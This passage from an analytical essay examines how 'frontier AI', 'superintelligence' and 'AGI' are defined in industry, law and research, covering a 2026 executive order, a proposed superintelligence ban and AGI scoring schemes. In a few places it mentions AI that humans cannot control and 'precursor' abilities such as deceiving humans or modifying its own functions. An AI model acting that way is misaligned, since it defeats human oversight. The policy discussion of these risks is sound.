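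The history of the phrase weakens this argument somewhat. A Chinese minister in 2018 and Chinese researchers in 2019 used "frontier AI" to mean advanced research or technology, probably without thinking of the American West. Legislators have since used the word to impose duties on AI companies rather than to give them more freedom. Schneier and Sanders could reply that a metaphor can have bad effects whatever its origin. But companies had strong financial reasons to use other people's data, and would presumably have done so even if everyone had called their products "advanced AI". The complaints about copyright and pay are serious but don't depend on the metaphor.

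### The danger behind the frontier

A more practical problem with a relative definition is that a law that uses one could stop covering an ability just as that ability becomes widely available. A model that can help a non-expert make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better model appears. The danger may even grow, because cheaper models gradually gain the same ability and more people can use them.

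Developers can also improve older models with little compute. The British government's paper lists better prompts, software tools and fine-tuning data among the methods. Distillation, or training a small model on a frontier model's outputs, makes catching up easier still. New York's original law would have covered a small model trained this way with 10²⁵ operations at a cost of $10 million, but the amended law does not.

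California's legislators acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. They accepted this gap in the law's coverage because they did not want to burden small companies.

The main argument for concentrating on the frontier is that new dangers usually appear there first. If developers and governments find a dangerous ability in the best models, they have some time to prepare before it spreads. This can work well for cyberattacks, since defenders with early access can fix their software. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons because vaccines and other protections can take much longer to develop and distribute.

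Anderljung and colleagues' fixed definition handles this better than the Bletchley one because a model stays in the category as long as it could be dangerous. But the category might eventually include thousands of models, many of them already downloaded and impossible to recall.

### Broad, but compared with what?

The July 2023 paper, the British government's paper and the latest versions of the three state laws all keep the three-way scheme's idea of breadth. Under these definitions, a model has to be "general-purpose" or a foundation model before its compute, danger or rank matters. Other tests don't require breadth. Biden's interim test, both versions of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act applied to any kind of AI model that took enough compute. The Bletchley Declaration included some narrow systems, and Trump's test concerns only cyber ability.

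Definitions of AGI usually compare a system with people, but no public definition of a frontier model requires it to match a person at anything. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with weapons and to acts that would be crimes if a human committed them, but only to describe possible disasters. Jagged abilities, where a model is strong at some tasks and weak at others, therefore don't complicate a compute threshold. They can still complicate a definition that compares a model with the best models, as the EU's upper tier does.

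| System | Could be dangerous (Anderljung and colleagues) | Matches the best models (Bletchley paper) | Foundation model above 10²⁶ operations (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | No, too narrow | No, too narrow | No |
| GPT-4 | Doubtful | Yes in 2023, no in 2026 | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Very probably | Yes | Probably, but its compute is unknown |
| Imagined system that can do any computer job | Yes, if it is a foundation model | Yes, if it is a single general-purpose model and appeared today | Depends on its compute |

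AlphaFold 2's training used only about 3% of the compute needed to meet even Biden's special threshold for biology. The compute test is the only one that leaves serious doubt about how to classify GPT-6.2 Astra.

The imagined system could do the computer-based work of a professional hacker or a weapons designer, so it would clearly be dangerous enough. But California defines a frontier model by the number of operations used to train it, so the system would not count if a developer trained it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, even though a badly designed chatbot trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would.

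## How has the meaning of "superintelligence" changed?

In Bostrom's sense, "superintelligence" meant an intellect far above people's in virtually every domain. It was the top category of the three-way scheme, and the term didn't need replacing because nobody had built anything that belonged in that category. Since 2023, companies have adopted the word as the name of their goal, two members of Congress have proposed a ban on superintelligence, and President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the word for AI of every kind. It can now refer to software as ordinary as a spam filter, as well as to a hypothetical machine that outthinks all of humanity.

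### A goal beyond AGI

OpenAI adopted the word in May 2023 in *Governance of superintelligence*, a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They applied it to future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most advanced projects. They said it was conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts' skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the world's largest companies. "Most domains" is slightly narrower than Bostrom's "virtually every domain", but such a system would still be far more capable than any one person.

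In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. OpenAI said it had chosen the term "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. The team's plan depended on that difference, because it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and use it to work out how to control systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, but Altman kept the distinction. In a January 2025 post, he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word".

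Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The word "safe" restricts how the system behaves without limiting what it can do. The founders' announcement doesn't define "superintelligence", but in his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever compared what he had in mind to a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little and is eager to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. That shifts the standard from what a system can already do to how well it learns. At first, such a system might program worse than an ordinary programmer, so it would not yet meet Bostrom's definition. It is closer to the "superhuman adaptable intelligence" that LeCun and his co-authors proposed in 2026.

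### "Personal" and "humanist"

In his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would give each person a system that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with the approach of others in the industry, who he said wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

On an earnings call the same day, he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. A single weakness would disqualify a system under this definition. But it sets a lower bar than Bostrom's for how far a system must surpass people, because any margin would be enough. The product described in the essay could be much weaker than either definition requires. Software that reminds someone to call a friend and suggests what to talk about needs no superhuman ability, so Meta could sell "personal superintelligence"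 without having built superintelligence.

People at Meta still use the demanding sense when they discuss danger. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning from Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Intelligence has no unit that would make "1000x smarter" precise, but Wang plainly meant something far more capable than an app that helps people keep up with their friends.

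Mustafa Suleyman introduced Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025 as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wrote that such systems would have limited autonomy and would "tend towards the domain specific". Bostrom's definition, however, excludes a system that is superior in only one domain.

One of Suleyman's examples was medicine. Microsoft had reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025) that its diagnostic system solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. The comparison favored the system, because the doctors could not consult colleagues or reference books. But even if it did as well in a real hospital, a system that was superhuman only at diagnosis would still be narrow AI, like AlphaFold. "Humanist" therefore changes the meaning of "superintelligence" more than "safe"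 or "personal" does, because Microsoft's version keeps the very high ability but gives up much of the breadth.

### Is superintelligence still far enough away?

Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still a useful term. She takes it to mean roughly AI that is far smarter than humans in most or all ways. She accepts that it is as fuzzy as "AGI", but says that everything it might mean is still very different from existing systems, as AGI was twenty years ago. She is not saying it is many years away, since nobody knows how long it will take to build.

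The reader who said that people with something to gain had bent the definition of AGI did not share this hope. That reader remembered artificial superintelligence as also having a clear meaning, a system at least as good as humanity at every task humanity can do, but already saw misleading definitions starting to appear. Altman's June 2025 claim that in some big sense ChatGPT was already more powerful than any human who had ever lived may be an example. Another reader thought people were using both terms as weapons, in which case better definitions would not help much.

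Toner is right that nothing yet built fits the word's usual meaning. AI is now better than nearly all mathematicians at proving theorems, but it is not far smarter than people in most ways. Progress toward superintelligence will probably be uneven, as it was for AGI. If a system outclassed every scientist but was a mediocre manager, people who cared mainly about discoveries might call it superintelligent, while anyone using Zuckerberg's "in every way" standard would not.

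Her defence also assumes that people reserve the word for something that doesn't exist, but the US government has used it for existing things since September 2026.

### The order of September 29

Trump announced "Super Intelligence" as the new name for AI at the UN General Assembly on September 22. He objected that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The order doesn't change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

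Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, found nothing in the order to suggest any consultation beyond a poll on Truth Social, Trump's social network. "Super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" in that poll with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. MIT Technology Review described a poll on X that offered "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", so there may have been two polls.

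The choice was unfortunate because the new name was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*. The order departs from that established meaning by defining Super Intelligence as the technologies and systems that 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) already calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and produces "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that affect a real or virtual environment. It describes such systems as perceiving an environment, automatically turning what they perceive into a model, and using the model to work out options.

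A modern spam filter fits this description. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox. It reads each message, applies a statistical model that it built from earlier messages, predicts whether the new one is junk and decides which folder to put it in. Spam filtering is one of Toner's standard examples of narrow AI, but it now counts as Super Intelligence for federal agencies because the definition requires neither breadth nor any particular level of ability.

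### The administration's reasons

The order, as quoted by Giella, describes today's technologies as far beyond what people envisioned when "artificial intelligence" first came into use. The administration also objects that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking, whereas frontier systems "amplify human ingenuity". On December 4 Trump called the new name "much more accurate", but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super".

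The historical reason is weak. The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They started from the conjecture that a machine could be made to simulate every aspect of learning and intelligence, so their expectations were high.

The order's reason based on what "today's frontier systems" can do is better, but it applies only to some AI, while the definition extends the new name to every system the statute covers. The order also describes frontier systems as increasingly representing "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". That wording treats Super Intelligence as something more than AI, but the definition makes the two identical.

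Politico described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The timing is consistent with this political explanation. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord on SI. But Trump had already renamed the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense, so he may not have needed a strategic reason to rename AI.

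### The missing definition

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition of SI for Congress, including any changes to the existing definition of AI. No draft seems to have become public by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. On December 6, Giella still gave the old statutory wording.

The draft could restore much of the older distinction by limiting SI to systems above some high level of ability, or it could make the merger permanent by putting the new name on the old definition. Wiley expects it to build on Kratsios's September 23 speech to the UN Security Council, in which he emphasised economic growth, scientific discovery and competitiveness and opposed new international bodies that could constrain innovation. It is unclear from these themes which systems the draft would count as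 SI.

### California, Congress and the agencies

California rejected the new name within a day. On September 30, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order for state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. He commented that super intelligence was "clearly not coming from the White House" (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

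A company that sells software to state and federal governments may now see the same kind of product called "AI" in a state tender and "SI" in a federal one. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes the order as a terminology challenge for people who run AI governance programmes, even though the legal definitions haven't changed. Wiley adds that federal language may diverge from international standards as well as state laws.

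Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed in a December 1 post that starting in 2027, Congress would not call AI "SI". He made an exception for frontier language models that have reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or come close to it. His exception keeps the older idea of superintelligence as a very high level of intelligence, although "close to" would include some systems below that level. Lieu can't speak for all of Congress, but only Congress can enact a new statutory definition, and his post suggests that a draft from Kratsios would meet resistance there.

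Federal agencies have mostly complied, but inconsistently. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, introduces it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names.

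Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) gives further examples from the first month:

- The Pentagon announced an initiative in the old terminology the day after the order.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities.
- The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms.
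- The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word, which is how the industry usually spells the hypothetical kind.

Some of this inconsistency is normal during a change of name and will probably fade, especially since Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". But the ambiguity will remain, because the more consistently agencies write "Super Intelligence" for everyday software, the harder it becomes to use the word for anything else. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new name more aspirational than accurate.

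### What would a ban on superintelligence ban?

In an October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the call for a prohibition in a March 2026 draft bill on data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

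Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then proposed a ban of their own. They announced it on September 3 as a way to stop the building of "machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and unveiled the bill on September 23, the day after Trump's speech at the UN. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system counts as artificial superintelligence if it meets either of two tests:

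- It has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks".
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

The first test is much weaker than Bostrom's definition. Roll Call describes the test as covering AI that exceeds human cognition, but the summary requires only that the AI match it. A system that matches people at most cognitive tasks is AGI by Google DeepMind's definition, so the bill would ban AGI under the name of superintelligence.

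The low bar matters because the penalties are severe. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, a company could face a "corporate death penalty", and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the ban, and that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the bill might prohibit a product already on sale. That would depend on whether "human" meant an average adult or an expert, and on how many domains made a "broad range", neither of which the summary specifies.

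The sponsors may well want a low bar, since a ban that applied only to machines far smarter than people might take effect too late. The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The policy is coherent, but a voter who hears "ban superintelligence" would not guess that the ban might cover current models.

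The executive order's renaming of AI would not change what the bill prohibits, because the bill has its own definition, but it could change how people understand the bill. The White House has promoted "super intelligence" with a competition for children, and the Energy Department pays for scientific projects under that name. To someone who knows the word from these programmes, a ban on superintelligence would sound absurdly broad. Opponents of the bill could encourage that impression just by using the government's official term.

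People can also make the opposite mistake. The administration's Super Intelligence Task Force recently issued guidance on corporate compliance, and a reader who knew only the older meaning might think officials were already supervising superhuman machines. Polls are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because a person who supports limits on "super intelligence" might have either meaning in mind.

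The sponsors' phrase "artificial superintelligence" is a partial solution, since federal agencies are supposed to avoid using "artificial intelligence" for ordinary AI. But the bill's own definition begins with "an artificial intelligence system". An agency that followed the order when paraphrasing the bill would have to call the banned technology a superintelligent "Super Intelligence system".

### Talks between the United States and China

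Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill in the week that Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. Sanders wanted Xi and Trump to agree to limit AI and rule out superintelligence, and the bill would make such international agreements an aim of US policy. But Trump had told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Trump used "AI", "SI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, so his remark was about leadership in AI as a whole. In the older sense of "superintelligence", it would have endorsed a race to build what Sanders wanted to prohibit. The two do disagree on substance, since Trump also opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But because they use the same word for different things, it is harder to tell whether Trump would object to a narrow agreement about machines far smarter than people, which is a separate question from whether the United States should lead in AI.

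A promise by the American and Chinese governments to keep "military super intelligence" under human control would cover drones and targeting software already in use if the term had its official American meaning, but nothing that either army has if it had the older meaning. Chinese has separate terms for artificial intelligence and superintelligence, so a translator would have to pick one, and a careless choice could leave the two countries with different promises.

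Negotiators can avoid this in a formal agreement by defining their terms. The risk is greater in speeches and short public statements, which rarely include definitions. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". His proposal doesn't need the word "superintelligence", though the two sides would still have to decide which systems to inspect.

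### The four test systems

The order replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence" but does not replace "AGI", so officials can still use "AGI" in its usual sense. This reverses the earlier sequence, in which superintelligence came after general intelligence. In government usage, every AI system is now Super Intelligence, and AGI is a more demanding category within it. An official who wants to warn about machines far smarter than people no longer has a distinct name for them, except "superintelligence", which is the same term without the space.

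| System | Bostrom's sense | First test in the proposed ban | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | No, one field only | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 | No | Probably not | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No, too uneven | Arguably | Yes |
| Imagined system that can do any computer job | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

AlphaFold 2 fits much of Microsoft's description of superintelligence, since it is very advanced and specialised and has almost no autonomy, but it is not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. GPT-4 was much broader, but too unreliable to match people in many of the fields it covered.

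GPT-6.2 Astra is the hardest case for the ban. It can match skilled people at many mathematical and programming tasks. If a court decided that the tasks it does well already made up a "broad range", the model's weaknesses elsewhere would not help OpenAI much.

The imagined system would clearly fall under the ban, because it matches competent professionals at every job done at a computer. It is less clearly superintelligent in the older sense. It doesn't have to greatly exceed people in any single domain, and could be no better at law than a good lawyer. But no person is competent at every profession, so its breadth would be far beyond any one person's.

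## Do the new terms solve the classification problem or avoid it?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then made the same claim without presenting it as a personal view. The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. After nearly four years of new terms, people were still arguing about the classification problem, which is where the three-way scheme puts a system that is broad but jagged.

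### Three jobs for one set of words

People once used the words "narrow", "general" and "super" to sort existing systems, to name a milestone that researchers hoped for or feared, and to mark the point at which AI would need special precautions. In "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) similarly write that the concept of AGI bears on people's goals for AI, their predictions about it and their view of its risks.

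When every working system was narrow, as chess programs were, a single line between narrow and general AI could describe a system's breadth, mark the milestone people were waiting for, and mark where the danger began. After GPT-4, one line could no longer serve all three purposes. The model was clearly broad, but few people thought it was the milestone, and legislators began to write duties for models like it without settling either point.

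Matthijs Maas's 2023 review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, suggests asking what a definition is for instead of looking for the best one. People who build AI need a definition that sets out their field's scope, its long-term goal and the steps toward it. People who study AI's effects need one that describes AI from the outside, together with the companies and users around it. Regulators need one that determines who has to do what.

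People with the same purpose may need different terms. An economist and an engineer may both want a milestone, but a growth rate of 30% is useful only to the economist, because the engineer cannot tell from it what to build next.

Regulators have the strictest requirements for a definition. Maas takes six from the legal researcher Jonas Schuett, who says that a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Another proposal adds that developers should be able to tell before release, and ideally before development, whether the law will apply. "AGI" fails most of these tests, which is a good reason to keep it out of a statute but a weaker reason for a laboratory to stop using it to describe its ambitions.

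### Changing the subject

Three claims about GPT-6.2 Astra may all be true without establishing whether it is a general intelligence: that OpenAI probably used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, that it is among the best models on the market, and that it has not yet changed the rate of economic growth.

This objection to the new terms is logically correct. A system can have large effects, or take a lot of compute to train, whether it is narrow or general. Thousands of narrow services could together be transformative, and the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered even a chess program if its training had used enough compute and money.

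The usual defense of the new terms is that nobody needs to know whether a system is AGI. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law, although botanists consider them fruit, and importers could then work out what duty they owed. Similarly, a regulator worried about biological weapons needs to know whether a model can help someone make one. Maas argues that what matters for law is a system's effects on society and its dangerous capabilities, which can appear in systems that are not fully general.

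People can also make plans without deciding whether a model is AGI. A model that can do most homework is a problem for teachers whatever it is called. The day after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called the model "proto-AGI" and argued that schools should not wait for agreement on the definition of AGI.

This reply works well when people know in advance which ability or effect they are worried about. When they don't, a system's breadth still matters in practice, even if whether it counts as AGI does not. A few tests of a program that reads X-rays can reveal most of what it does, but the same number of tests of GPT-6.2 Astra would leave thousands of possible uses unexamined. The EU's legislators ran into this difficulty when they tried to regulate AI by intended purpose.

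Dropping the word "AGI" from public debate also has a drawback. Several leading companies say they are trying to build AGI, and Maas thinks that using their term lets the public examine that goal and perhaps reject it. Even people who doubt the companies will succeed can use the term this way. People who debate only in terms of FLOP can decide which models need a safety report, but they will struggle to discuss whether anyone should be trying to replace most human work.

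### The old distinction inside the new definitions

Another objection is that several of the new terms, like "AGI", still require someone to decide how general a system must be to qualify. The EU's definition requires "significant generality". California's requires a foundation model, which is broad by definition. Amodei's list of properties for powerful AI begins with a general ability to solve problems, and the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed would cover AI that matches people across a "broad range" of tasks.

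The objection does not apply to every term. Cotra's version of transformative AI depends on economic growth, and the federal government's secret test covers only skill at cyber operations. The objection is also limited because a definition can mention breadth without being hard to apply to a system with uneven abilities. The difficulty depends on where the definition sets its standard and how it combines results from different tasks.

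A hypothetical system does five tasks, ranking at the 99th, 95th, 80th, 30th and 10th percentiles compared with skilled people. The table shows whether it would meet three possible standards.

| Standard | On at least one task? | On most tasks? | On every task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 50th percentile | Yes | Yes | No |
| 90th percentile | Yes | No | No |

Under the lowest standard, the system's unevenness doesn't affect whether it qualifies. Under the higher ones, the answer depends on how its results on different tasks are combined. The EU's requirement of competence at a wide range of tasks seems to work like a low standard, so GPT-4 is easy to classify under it. Definitions of AGI tend to set the standard near human level, in the middle of the range of current systems' abilities, where unevenness makes classification hardest.

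The EU's term solves part of the classification problem by requiring much less of a system than AGI does. The proposed ban on superintelligence leaves the problem unsolved because it applies a human-level standard to an unspecified number of tasks.

### What a convention can fix

Intelligence probably has no natural gap between "not general" and "general", so any line will have borderline cases. Ben Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, concludes that people draw a precise line only because they have decided that "enough is enough".

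People often accept arbitrary cutoffs. A voting age has to be set somewhere, even though nobody thinks teenagers become wiser on their eighteenth birthday. A model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model under California law and one trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ is not, although the 2% difference is much smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission allows in compute estimates. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage similarly proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, but they could have chosen seven or nine.

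A precise convention is still a poor one if it specifies the wrong thing. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned states from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". According to Maas, the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. The drafters had used orbit as a stand-in for the danger they had in mind, which failed to cover this system. Maas calls this "governance misspecification", and compute thresholds run the same risk.

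Conventions also can't settle every disagreement about AGI. They can fix how many tasks count as "most" or which percentile counts as competent. But OpenAI's charter concerns paid work, while Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system learns. These are different quantities, so no cut-off on one will satisfy people who care about the other.

Even "human-level" has no fixed reference point, according to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine the results. The paper adds that humans are not fully general either, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. The paper makes a good argument against one-sentence definitions, but a researcher can still compare a system with people by choosing a sample of people and a list of tasks and publishing both.

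### Grading AGI

Some researchers have responded by keeping "AGI" and making those choices explicit. Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier accounts of AGI or something close to it, including the Turing test and OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

- A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works or whether it is conscious.
- It should cover both breadth and level.
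- It should require mental tasks, including learning new ones, but not physical tasks.
- Showing that a system can do the tasks should be enough, even if nobody has put it to work.
- The tasks should be ones that people value in real life.
- It should describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

Rival definitions of AGI fit different stages in the paper's table. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots such as GPT-4 were already AGI because they could do so many things. That claim corresponds to "Emerging AGI", which requires only the ability of an unskilled person. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to "Virtuoso AGI", at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and many other definitions fit "Competent AGI", at the 50th percentile. People who seem to disagree about whether AGI exists may only have different stages in mind.

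A system's grade is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. If "most" means more than half, performance on almost half the tasks may not affect the grade. A system that is expert at 51 tasks out of 100 and hopeless at the other 49 could count as Expert AGI and rank above a system that is competent at all 100, though employers would often prefer the second system.

Morris and colleagues knew that grades would hide this kind of unevenness, so they recommended that developers publish the mix of levels a system reaches across tasks. In September 2023 they judged the best chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. Mathematics has since gone from a weakness to a strength, which shows how quickly such a profile can become outdated.

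The table also has six levels but only two categories of breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this either-or treatment. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposes five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are. This scale would describe GPT-4 better than the single word "general", but it creates four boundaries to dispute instead of one.

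### Scoring AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives AI systems a percentage score instead of a grade. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The test is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper divides intelligence into ten areas, each counting for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

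| Area (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

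The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the totals because they describe a jagged system directly and show developers what is missing. GPT-5, for example, had full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, a test that includes recalling the ending of a draft novel the user had shared the day before.

The totals depend heavily on how the paper combines its ten results. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but they calculate the total as a simple sum, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. If the total were the lowest of the ten results instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, and the 30-point gap between them would disappear. They acknowledge the problem, saying that a system with 90% overall and zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten results.

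The score in each area also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis could not have raised a later model's mathematics score. A ceiling makes sense in a definition of human-level AI, but it would be a serious fault in a measure of danger, because a model could become far better than any person at something harmful without its score changing.

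Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the term "AGI", but they use separate terms for dangerous systems, which "AGI" was once also used to mark. They define "Pandemic AI" (which could create a new pathogen), "Cyberwarfare AI", and "Recursive AI" (which could do all of AI research by itself), and they say that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

The definition has held up reasonably well as a way to settle arguments. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades several approaches to judging claims about AGI, praises it because psychologists had drawn up the ten-part structure in advance. A company therefore can't drop the areas where its model does badly without openly changing the definition. The paper also finds it unclear whether a system may rely on a person's prompts or must work unaided.

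Hendrycks and colleagues have not officially updated their scores, and in August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a further proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks, then show where the system falls in the human range for each faculty. They argue that earlier efforts, including the 2025 scores, leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own paper profiles only imaginary systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several of the faculties.

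A system's rating depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, while the 2023 levels use adults who already have the skill being tested. A program that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would be above the median by the 2026 method and below it by the 2023 one.

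Most people would also fail a test that requires being above the median in all ten faculties, even though the test is meant to identify human-level intelligence. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass (½ multiplied by itself ten times). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the actual share would be much larger, but still well below half.

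Researchers also have to decide what they are testing. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues turn off search for some tests and regard search engines and very long prompts as "contortions" that hide a poor memory. This choice can greatly change the results. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores are correct, but for different combinations of model and software.

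These proposals come closest to solving the classification problem because they are at least meant to describe how broad and how capable a system is. But the more accurately they describe a system with uneven abilities, the less they classify it. A profile of ten percentiles doesn't need a name, and reducing it to a yes or no brings back the choice between "most" and "all".

### Is there a threshold to name?

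The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the search for a better definition is a mistake. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), they argue that no level of capability will bring sudden effects, so the term has no threshold to mark. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed world politics at once. They expect AGI to bring neither clear proof of success nor immediate effects. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, some commentators called it AGI while others saw only a marginal improvement.

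Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fatal flaw in each:

- **Effects on the world.** OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but that depends on society as well as on the system. However capable an AI is, it can't do everything a medical researcher does unless people allow it to run experiments on patients.
- **Internal workings.** Some researchers want to know whether a system truly understands or reasons as people do. This is very hard to observe, and systems can pass tests of behaviour without it.
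- **Performance on tests.** Developers can improve a system's scores without making it more useful.

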